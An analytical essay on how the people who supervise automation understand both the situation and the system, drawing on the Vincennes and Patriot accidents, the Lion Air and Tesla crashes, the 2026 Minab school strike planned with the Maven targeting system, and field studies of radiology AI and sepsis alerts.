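On 3 July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship had an Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and helps the crew to classify them and choose weapons. The US Navy's Fogarty report compared the system's data with what the crew had reported. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, the inquiry found that Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, while the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship.

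The crew therefore misunderstood the situation even though correct information was available to them. Whether they also misunderstood the system depends on why they reported a descent, and investigators and later researchers have disagreed about the reason.

The Navy and Congress pointed to "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect a particular event unconsciously ignore or reinterpret evidence that does not fit. The ship was investigating reports of attacks by Iranian speedboats, so an air attack would have seemed plausible. On this account, the crew could have misjudged the aircraft even if they fully understood Aegis.

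Later examinations put more weight on the displays. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work that out by comparing readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. The crew had only about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. They may also have mistaken the falling distance to the aircraft for a falling altitude. Someone who knows exactly how such a display works can still subtract incorrectly or read the wrong column.

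Another explanation would make this largely a failure of system understanding. Aegis labelled each aircraft with a track number. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, the system may have automatically given the airliner a new number that another American ship was using for it. The old number then passed to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the Vincennes crew asked about the old number, they would have received the altitudes of the Navy aircraft, which was descending. Aegis had no alert for the change of number. In this version, the crew misjudged what the airliner was doing because they were mistaken about which aircraft the data came from.

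Ding presents the renumbering only as a possibility, and more than one of these explanations may be true. Kahn and colleagues use Aegis as an example of harm from a bias against automation. That description fits a crew who trusted their expectations over their screens, but not a crew who relied on the system to keep the same number attached to the same aircraft.

Evidence about how well individuals knew the equipment is limited. *Newsweek* reported that the officer responsible for directing the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers, and a fellow officer described him covering his screen with sticky notes. This suggests poor system understanding, but it is an anecdote about one man and does not explain why several people reported a descent.

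### Friendly aircraft that looked like threats

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system engaged friendly aircraft three times. On 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery and destroyed it without causing casualties. About a week later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

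The Patriot crews depended almost entirely on the machine for information about what was in the air. In the Tornado case, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British inquiry that Ding quotes. The system is supposed to recognise friendly aircraft by exchanging coded radio signals with them. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, concluded in 2005 that this identification had performed poorly and had shown the same weakness in training exercises.

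It is harder to establish what the crews knew about this weakness. Ding writes that most of the identification problems were well known to operators and pilots, and that pilots feared flying near Patriot units because the radars so often locked on to them. But testers had discovered that the system could also mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the Army had neither corrected this fault nor included it in operator training. A crew might therefore have known that the system was bad at recognising friendly aircraft without knowing that something it labelled a missile could be an aircraft.

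A crew with a minute to decide cannot use general distrust to tell a false missile from a real one, and if they hold fire whenever they are in doubt, a real missile may kill them. If they know that the system sometimes labels aircraft as missiles, they have a specific reason to check the label against the object's speed and height. Even that knowledge might not have helped in the F/A-18 accident, because nearby Patriot radars may have interfered with one another and produced tracks of missiles that did not exist.

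The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Ding doubts that this would have helped much, because even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system. Kahn and colleagues attribute more to the organisation. They argue that training, doctrine and certification can create a bias towards the machine, as in the Army's use of Patriot, or towards the human, as in the Navy's use of Aegis. The two explanations are compatible, because a crew with no other source of information may have little choice but to accept the machine's label, and may also have learned to accept it.

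### Placing the accidents

The table includes the earlier Lion Air crew because they are the only people among these cases who met the fault and landed safely.

| People | Understanding of the situation | Understanding of the system | Where the case fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain View driver | Poor in the last six seconds | Good knowledge of the fault | He knew the road well, and he also missed what the car was doing |
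| Lion Air 610 crew | Partial: they felt the nose drop but doubted their speed and altitude | Poor | The sensor fault confused the instruments as well as MCAS |
| Previous Lion Air crew | Good after they had compared instruments | Good enough to stop the movement, but wrong about its cause | Their understanding grew during the flight |
| Vincennes crew | Poor | Disputed | The explanations of the reported descent imply different gaps |
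| Patriot crews | Poor | Probably incomplete | They had almost no way to know the situation except through the system |

The Mountain View driver comes closest to understanding the system without understanding the situation, and the crew of Lion Air 610 come closest to the reverse. These two cases support the claim that a person can have one kind of understanding without the other, although none of the cases separates the two completely. The driver already knew about the fault but did not use that knowledge at the critical moment, much like the inert knowledge of the pilots whom Sarter and Woods tested. The Lion Air pilots knew what the aircraft was doing better than they knew how high or how fast it was flying.

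Lion Air 610 also shows how one fault can damage both kinds of understanding at once. The faulty sensor supplied data to MCAS, the stall warning and the captain's speed and altitude displays, so the crew had to work out what was wrong with the automation while doubting the instruments they needed to do so. Before the aircraft entered service, Boeing had its pilots practise responding to an unwanted stabiliser movement in a simulator, but without the false sensor reading and the warnings that would accompany it. In effect, Boeing tested whether pilots with a clear picture of the situation could cope with a system they did not understand.

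### From automation that acts to aids that recommend

Tesla's Autopilot and MCAS moved the vehicle without requiring anyone's approval, so not everything about these two accidents applies to a hospital alert. A driver who looks away while the car steers itself towards a barrier sees neither the road nor the system's latest action, and has seconds to recover. A nurse who sees an alert banner can usually take a few minutes to examine the patient.

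The driver's failure to use what he knew is more relevant to a ward. A nurse may have learned in training that pain sets off the alert but not think of it at ten at night with six other patients to look after. A hospital could put the reminder on the banner, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with their message about unusual apartments. Knowledge of a machine's faults can also be lost at a handover. If a nurse discovers that a monitor is sending old readings and tells nobody, her colleague on the next shift will not know about the fault, like the crew who took over the aircraft in Jakarta.

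The two military systems are closer to decision aids, since a person had to decide to fire on the airliner and, by the British account, on the Tornado. But the person who decides does not always have time to investigate. The crews had four minutes on the Vincennes and one minute at the Patriot battery, which left them little chance to question the label on the screen. When time is that short, a person's approval may add little to the machine's decision, even if the person is formally the one who decides.

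### Design and procurement as the cause

Ding attributes the military accidents to decisions made years earlier, when the systems were being bought and designed. He argues that the armed forces usually buy software by a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it only near the end, when changing the basic design would cost too much. Operators are then left with awkward displays and known faults. If he is right, asking what the crews understood draws attention away from the people who made the accidents likely, because the crews were only the last people who could have prevented them.

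Ding's evidence on Aegis includes the account of Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had used earlier systems on ships in the Vietnam War and worked for the contractor, RCA, in the 1970s. Jaffe argued unsuccessfully for an indicator that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He recalls that the Navy's review of the requirements amounted to one meeting of a few hours. The 153-page Fogarty report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but, by Ding's count, never mentions RCA.

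The clearest example is an earlier Patriot failure. In 1991, a battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long. They understood the system but misjudged how soldiers used it, a mistake that earlier contact with those soldiers might have corrected.

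The aircraft's design also explains some of what the Lion Air pilots did not know. According to the KNKT, Boeing needed MCAS partly so that the 737 MAX would handle like the previous model and pilots would not need simulator training to fly it. Boeing assumed that any pilot would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, whatever the cause, and respond correctly. The aircraft should also have displayed a message when its two angle sensors disagreed, but a software error removed the message from aircraft without an optional indicator, including Lion Air's. The KNKT believes that the earlier crew would probably have reported such a message, and that mechanics would then have found the faulty sensor.

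The supervisors' understanding still matters under these explanations. A missing indicator or an undescribed function causes an accident by leaving someone with a false or incomplete belief, and it is useful to know which belief. The renumbered track and the missing climb indicator, for instance, were both design problems but would need different fixes. The disagreement is more about remedies. A buyer who blames training will send the crews on a course, while one who blames procurement will involve the crews in the design.

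Better design can also reduce how much the supervisor has to understand. After the KNKT published its report, Boeing announced that MCAS would operate only if both sensors agreed and would respond only once to a false reading. The response would be limited so that pilots could always overcome it with the control column. With these changes, a pilot who did not know about MCAS would be in much less danger. Boeing also promised fuller manuals and training.

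For the car, NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists two similar measures, preventing the automation from running in conditions it was not designed for and monitoring the driver's attention effectively. The NTSB had recommended both in 2017, before the Mountain View crash. At the speed the driver was travelling, his Tesla would give its first warning only after failing to detect his hands for three minutes. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, a discussion of the NTSB's findings, also emphasises interface design and calls for minimum legal requirements.

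Ding's case against the waterfall process is weaker than his individual examples. Besides the two air defence systems, he studies a naval collision in 2017 that killed ten sailors. The destroyer's commander often ran the steering system in a backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of its automatic functions. The crew became confused about which station controlled the propellers, which resembles a mode error. Ding compares these three failures with one success, planning software that the US Air Force developed with continual feedback from its users and relied on during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. He acknowledges that this was a single mission. He does not count the systems built by the waterfall process that crews have operated safely for years, so the comparison cannot show how much the process raises the risk of accidents.

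### What investigators can and cannot establish

Investigators know the outcome, and this affects which facts look important. Anyone who reads the Lion Air report knows that the stabiliser was the danger. The crew had a stall warning, several conflicting messages and eight changes of heading from the controller, and had no reason to know in advance which of these mattered most. Their apparent failure to understand the machine may have been a reasonable choice about what to deal with first.

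Evidence from before an accident is less open to this problem. Examples include the Mountain View driver's text message and a report on Aegis by the General Accounting Office, which audits US government programmes. The report appeared three weeks after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, but the office had finished its interviews by March 1988. It had already found that the tests of Aegis were unrealistic, partly because crews could guess when a simulated attack was coming and from which direction. A crew could do well in these tests without showing that they could pick out a threat among ordinary traffic.

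An investigation's purpose also affects what it finds. The KNKT warns that its reports cover only matters of safety and may mislead readers who use them for anything else. Its staff wanted to prevent another crash, so they did not need to establish whether the pilots' knowledge of the aircraft was separate from their knowledge of its automation. Ding suspects that military inquiries are more seriously biased, because serving officers usually conduct them and may avoid implicating the senior officials who bought the equipment.

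Accidents are also a poor sample of how people supervise automation, because investigators rarely examine a shift on which somebody caught the error. The driver's two successful corrections at Mountain View are known only because he later died there. The barrier also makes his crash harder to interpret, because vehicles had struck it at least five times in the previous three years. One of those crashes, 11 days before his, had crushed the cushion in front of the barrier, and the NTSB concluded that he would most likely have survived if the authorities had repaired the cushion.

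People who are inattentive in the same way often come to no harm. Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested Autopilot shortly before its first fatal US accident in 2016. He had become so comfortable with it that he missed his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, but he arrived safely, so nobody investigated his journeys. He acknowledged that this was not a recommended use, so he too knew what the driver was supposed to do and did not do it.

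A list of failures also cannot show how reliable a system is. Three of Patriot's 12 engagements in the 2003 war, or 25%, were of friendly aircraft. This alarming figure does not show how often the system misidentified friendly aircraft, because it leaves out those that flew past without being engaged, and the odds calculation needs their number. If the system had correctly ignored only 40 friendly aircraft, its label would deserve very little trust, but its record would be much better if it had ignored 40,000.

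One count in the Lion Air report includes flights that ended safely. Between 2001 and 2018, Boeing recorded 30 flights across its models in which the stall warning went off. Twenty-one returned to their departure airport, three diverted to another and five continued to their destination, including the earlier Lion Air flight. What the crew did on the remaining flight is unknown. The count shows that crews have often faced an alarming and sometimes false warning without an accident, though nobody wrote a long report on what most of those pilots understood. It does not show how well pilots would have coped with the fault that destroyed flight 610, because all the flights except the earlier Lion Air one were on older models without MCAS.

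## The Minab school strike of 2026: not knowing how old the data were

The investigators' reports on the Mountain View and Lion Air crashes are public, but the US Department of Defense has not released its review of a missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Much of the evidence therefore comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. By their account, military records described the building as it had been about a decade earlier, and the people who approved the strike either did not know how old the records were or knew and went ahead.

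American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. Counts of the dead differ. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said the strike had killed 150 students (Ali and Stewart, Reuters, 2026, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*). Iranian officials put the toll at no fewer than 175 people (New York Times, 2026), and state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed (CNN, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). Later counts are lower. Airwars, a group that researches conflicts, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168 (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156, including 120 pupils (Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries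 the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*).

### What the Maven Smart System does

The US military planned its strikes on Iran with the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the system. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to attack and with which weapons. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems to do this.

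During the planning for Iran, Maven also suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was part of the system. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven. The New York Times adds that Claude helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

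Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which is in charge of the war, said people would always make the final decision to shoot. If so, Maven falls roughly between steps three and five on Sheridan's scale, where a person still has to approve the action.

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures measure object recognition, but by most accounts the false description at Minab came from a record that people had made years before. An officer could have known Maven's recognition rates exactly without knowing how old that record was.

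### The checks that people were supposed to make

The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each has a reference number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. The agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency itself or Central Command's intelligence staff, according to a person who described the process to The Washington Post. Before a strike, officers nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it.

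Several people should also have checked whether the information was still correct. The New York Times reports that Central Command is responsible for verifying what it receives from intelligence agencies, and that intelligence officers should compare old entries with newer satellite images or other data. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers look at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for software to compare old and new images. The sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this comparison at Minab.

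There is also an optional procedure called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command used the procedure.

A long chain of approvals can make an entry look better supported than it is. If the lawyer, the planner and the commander all rely on the same old record, their agreement adds no new evidence that the building is military. The New York Times compares Minab with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site.

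### From naval compound to strike list

The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to The New York Times's analysis of satellite images, the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Workers removed the watchtowers near the building, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink. According to The Washington Post's analysis, the wall dates from 2015 and the separate entrances from between mid-2015 and early 2016.

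In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's summary of a June report carried by Bloomberg and the *Los Angeles Times*. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

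The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. But Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, writes that a commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, the military's images were old but probably recent enough to show a school. The description in the database was older than the images, and anyone who began with it may have seen the yard as part of a base, in which case the age of the description would matter more than the age of the images.

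Published accounts differ on how the building was labeled. One of The Washington Post's sources said the record listed it as a factory. Another said an arms depot in the same area was a target, but did not know whether the missile had hit the wrong building or officials had mistaken the school for the depot. The Decoder reports that the building was listed as a naval facility. If the missile was meant for the depot and hit the school instead, the strike would be much weaker evidence about old data, but the preliminary findings reported in March do not support that version.

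Some officers may have had a last chance to notice that the data were old. In July, three sources told CNN that senior commanders had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre*). The alerts were in the software that officers use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Commanders approved the targets anyway, which two of the sources attributed to "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war (Zachary Cohen, CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

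### How the explanations changed

The main reports since March have given progressively fuller explanations, and the later ones give more weight to how people used the software.

| Date in 2026 | Report | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | The New York Times, then Ali and Stewart for Reuters | Officers used outdated data. Officials told the *Times* that new technology was unlikely to be the cause |
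| 18 March | Albergotti for Semafor | The people who compiled and checked the target lists were at fault, not AI |
| Late June | Bloomberg, summarised by The Decoder | An analyst's correction stayed in a tool with no link to the target database |
| 7 July | CNN, summarised by The New Arab | Commanders overrode warnings that the intelligence was old |
| About 20 September | Bloomberg, summarised by Erfan | Officials involved in the unreleased review blamed flawed intelligence, old images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI |

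The officials who spoke in March and those who spoke in September could both be right about AI. Software can pass on an error that people made, and people can still rely on the software too much to look for that error. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify faulty intelligence without having created it. Albergotti's sources thought AI would probably have avoided this mistake, since a closer look at the satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Their claim is about what AI could do if someone assigned it the task, and it does not show what Maven's users thought it was already doing.

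Maven had cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. According to the September report, some Central Command staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it might not have caught this error.

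This account comes from Erfan, who writes an openly partisan newsletter and was summarising a Bloomberg article. Officials had described an unreleased document to Bloomberg. Erfan writes in the headline that the Pentagon blames AI, but the summary lists overreliance on AI as only one of several failures. Another was the loss of people whose job was to protect civilians. Central Command's team for this had shrunk from ten to one, and nobody in that role reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

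### Warnings unseen, imagined and overridden

The reports describe three ways that warnings failed. The analyst's note never reached the people who chose the targets. Some staff expected a flag from Maven that never existed. Commanders overrode the alerts in the targeting software.

The note was in a different tool, so a targeting officer would not have found it by paying closer attention to the screen. Training could at most have taught the officer that the database did not receive corrections from every other tool, and that an entry with no correction might therefore still be wrong. Only a link between the two tools, or a person who copied the note across, would have shown that this particular building had changed.

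The staff who expected a flag had a false belief about the software, and such a belief can make a reviewer underestimate the chance that an entry is wrong. Suppose that 1% of sites change use each year. Nearly 10% of ten-year-old entries would be wrong, or about 96 in a list of 1,000. If a reviewer believes that the software flags nine in ten wrong entries and never flags a correct one, an entry without a flag appears to have about a 1% chance of being wrong. But if the software does not check for old intelligence, the chance is still nearly 10%. A nurse makes the same mistake when she takes reassurance from the lack of an alert from software that has stopped receiving data.

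Palantir's defence depends on distinguishing its software from the data that other people put into it. That may be a fair way to divide responsibility between a supplier and its customer, but those staff still needed to understand the system. In particular, they needed to know before the strike that Maven was not responsible for finding faults in the intelligence.

Anyone who read the overridden alerts, however, knew that the data were old, so these commanders would have learned nothing new from more transparency of the same kind. They may have judged that the entries were probably still right because military bases rarely move. They may also have assumed that somebody else would check, or decided to accept the risk. Of these, only the assumption that somebody else would check would be a mistake about how the targeting process worked.

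An alert that intelligence is old also doesn't show what has changed. The published reports do not give the number of entries that carried the alert, but if there were hundreds, a commander could not have used it to distinguish the school from a naval base that was still in use. A warning as specific as the message about odd apartments would have included the fact that a wall now separated this building from the base.

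But even a general warning can justify a general precaution. If the rate of change were only a tenth of the one supposed above, a list of 1,000 ten-year-old entries would still contain about ten errors. A commander could correctly judge each target to be probably valid and still almost certainly approve some that were not. The sensible response to such a warning is to recheck the list or postpone the targets that nobody has had time to recheck.

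Checking this building might have been quick. Ali and Stewart found archived copies of the school's website, and Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that the school appeared in Iranian business listings. But if each check took two hours, a figure invented for illustration, 100 analysts would need 20 hours to check a thousand targets. The New York Times reports that intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at such headquarters, but one of The Washington Post's sources thought the number of targets could have overwhelmed them.

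### Who understood what

According to these accounts, nobody who approved the strike knew that the building was a school. The 2019 analyst probably knew, or at least knew that the building had changed. If the analyst believed that the note would reach the people who planned strikes, then the analyst understood the situation but not the system. But the analyst may have known that the tools were not linked and had no better way to report the change. The analyst was also recording intelligence in 2019, not supervising Maven in 2026, so the case fits the question only loosely.

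The commanders who overrode the alerts come closest to the reverse, because they knew the age of the system's data but were wrong about the building. Their knowledge may have been less specific than that, since the reports describe warnings about the target list and the databases but do not establish that a commander read an alert attached to the school's own entry.

The staff who expected Maven to catch old intelligence lacked an understanding of both the system and the situation. They knew the building mainly through records and images, much as the Patriot crews knew aircraft as symbols on a screen, so their mistake about the records also made them wrong about the building. Unlike a crew with one minute to fire, the planners had a fixed target and could have ordered a new image or searched for the address. A better understanding of the system would have given them a reason to do so, although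 it would not have told them that the building was a school.

Legal expertise helps little when the facts are wrong. Albergotti's military experts said that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. But a legal adviser who read that the building was a naval facility could apply the law correctly to that description and still approve an attack on children. The law may also have required verifying the description.

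The strike offers two possible examples of one kind of understanding without the other, but both depend on what particular people believed. If the reports of overridden alerts are accurate, the strike gives firmer support to a narrower point, that a person can know data are old and still not find out what is wrong with them. In a hospital, showing when a blood pressure reading was taken is therefore useful only if the nurse has the time and authority to take another.

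Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, from which the present system grew, holds the command responsible. According to The Decoder, he saw no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, and said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. Lawfare also attributes the problem to how the Pentagon selects targets, not to whether it used AI. The former officials O'Connor cites say that the software largely performed as programmed, but that the people using it may have been unable to keep up. If they are right, better knowledge of Maven would not have helped unless commanders had also allowed more time.

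### What the unpublished review could settle

Lawmakers whom Cohen cites say that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a report on the strike in April. A US official told Cohen that the later delay occurred because the failures went back years and involved several layers, and so needed further examination. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 15 October Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to withhold the review until after the 3 November elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

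Five days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the investigation was continuing and the results would come out in due time, according to *Hegseth* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. Searches of November's news found no sign that the results had been released.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, and concluded that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", Crust News reports. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

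Without the review, it is impossible to say whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only passed on an entry from an old list. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. It is also unclear whether the alerts CNN described appeared in Maven or in separate software. If they appeared in Maven, it is hard to see why some staff thought it had failed to warn them, unless those staff saw different screens or expected a more specific warning.

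"Overreliance on AI" could also mean several things. Staff may have believed that Maven checked the age of its data, which would be a failure of system understanding. Or they may have known that it did not, but had no time to check the age themselves. The investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Cohen's sources say that Central Command has restricted those interviews to a handful of officers. The interviews would also record what people remembered after learning that children had died. A log of which alerts appeared beside the school's entry, who dismissed them and when would be better evidence, if the software kept one.

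## Field studies and surveys of people who use decision aids

Most of the evidence about what Maven's users believed comes from people recalling events after children had died. Field researchers, by contrast, can watch people while they use a decision aid, or interview them while they still use it every day. But they cannot plant errors in the software, as experimenters can, and they often never learn which of its results were wrong.

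### Radiologists who received results without reasons

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours watching over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. One department looked for lung cancer on CT scans, another for breast cancer on mammograms, and the third judged the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays, each with a different AI tool. All three tools had roughly matched radiologists in published tests, but none gave a reason for its results.

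The radiologists formed their own opinion before they looked at the tool's result, which is one of the remedies for anchoring that Sterz and colleagues describe. In most of the cases the researchers saw, the tool's result then differed from the radiologist's opinion. This left radiologists in all three departments less certain, because they could not tell what the tool had based its result on. A breast radiologist could not see why it had marked some calcium deposits but not others that looked identical. Two bone-age radiologists discussed whether their tool relied on the wrist bones, which might have been a reason to disagree with it, but neither knew. Software existed that could show which parts of the X-ray most affected that tool's result, but the hospital had not installed it.

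Only the lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses in response to the tool. When it marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, compared older scans and scrolled through neighbouring images to see whether the spot continued, as a blood vessel would. One radiologist checked three unexpected marks, accepted two and rejected the third. Another worked out that two marks were bone, which can look like a nodule.

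The radiologists examined the patient's scan more closely, which Lebovitz and colleagues call interrogating the AI, although the radiologists had no way to question the tool. Looking more closely rarely told them why the tool had marked a spot, but it helped them decide whether the spot was a nodule, which was what they needed to know. They made up for their poor understanding of the system by improving their understanding of the situation.

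This worked because the radiologists reading CT scans had more to look at. A CT scan consists of many thin slices, which a radiologist can view from several angles. The bone-age radiologists had one X-ray and a textbook of standard images. When the tool disagreed with them, they could only look at the same images again, and they rarely changed their minds. The breast radiologists had several views of each patient, but they saw more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on each. They usually glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed them.

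The tools also differed in how well they suited the radiologists' work. Lung radiologists worried most about missing a nodule, which a mark on the scan can help them avoid. Breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant, and an unexplained mark is much less useful for that decision. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that time, the richness of the images and the tool's ability to reduce uncertainty may all matter, but they could not separate these effects with only three departments.

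The researchers also could not tell whether the lung radiologists' diagnoses improved, because they had no long-term record of what happened to the patients. In one breast case, a radiologist worried about an area that the tool had not marked, and a colleague later judged it benign from new images. The tool may have been right, but nobody could be sure. The study therefore shows that one group took the AI's results seriously, but not that it used them well. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI predictions changed radiologists' estimates without making them more accurate on average.

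### Sepsis alerts and the staff who receive them

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that warns of it. These warnings are the closest real equivalent to the red banner on the invented ward.

At Duke University Hospital, the two kinds of knowledge were largely held by different people. Specialist nurses working elsewhere in the hospital used a program called Sepsis Watch to monitor the risk scores of everyone in the emergency department. If a score was high, the nurse read the patient's record and telephoned the emergency doctor. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of these nurses and seven doctors for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. One nurse would not argue with a doctor who had ruled out sepsis, because the doctor knew the patient and the nurse was only looking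 at a screen.

However, the nurses did not understand the program well either. Before the launch, the hospital had trained them in person and told both nurses and doctors how accurate the model was overall, but both groups said they did not know enough to judge whether it was valid. Doctors sometimes asked why a patient counted as high-risk, and the nurses could not tell them.

The nurses coped by reading the record before calling so that they had something to say about the patient, combining several patients in one call, and avoiding calls just before a change of shift. Some also waited for more information to appear in the record before calling about a patient the model had flagged. Like the lung radiologists, they learned more about the case to make up for a result they could not explain. But waiting used up some of the time that an early warning is meant to provide.

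Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a community hospital that used an alert system called TREWS. The system had learned combinations of warning signs from past patients' records, but some of the clinicians thought it checked whether a patient's readings had crossed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done. The clinicians used it anyway, and did not think knowing the reasons for a particular alert would change their decisions. They learned how it behaved by watching it with different patients. When they disagreed with it, they relied on their own judgement, and several mentioned signs at the bedside that the software could not detect.

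These clinicians nearly fit the description of people who understand the situation but not the system, although nobody tested how well they understood their patients. Their mistake about thresholds could matter if TREWS raised an alert for a patient whose readings were each only slightly abnormal, because a clinician who expected one extreme reading might dismiss the alert. The developers had reduced this risk after feedback from staff by making the software wait for a sign of organ damage, which gave clinicians something to check but delayed the alerts.

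Epic makes the most widely used sepsis software in these studies, as well as the deterioration index that Arvelo and colleagues studied. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024) interviewed five doctors and five nurses in Chicago who used the first version of the sepsis software. The alert did not clearly show why it had appeared, and staff could not reopen it once closed, so nurses found it hard to discuss with doctors. Staff found the system counterproductive after surgery, when alerts were predictable.

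The Chicago staff often dismissed an alert if it conflicted with their own assessment or if they were already investigating sepsis. Dismissing an alert is reasonable when staff are already investigating, because it adds nothing. Dismissing alerts they disagree with is riskier, because if they reject all of them, the software can never correct their mistakes. How much this matters depends on how often the software is right when staff are wrong, which interviews cannot measure.

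### How often the alerts are right

In earlier research cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the first version of Epic's software detected 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and 12% of its positive results in that group were correct. Epic released a second version in 2022. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still had the first.

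Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. For each health system, they found the cutoff score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio for scores at or above that cutoff, calculated from their published figures.

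| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | Patients who developed sepsis | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 13% | about 3.5 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 26% | about 5 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 3.5% | 25% | about 10 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 20% | about 15 |

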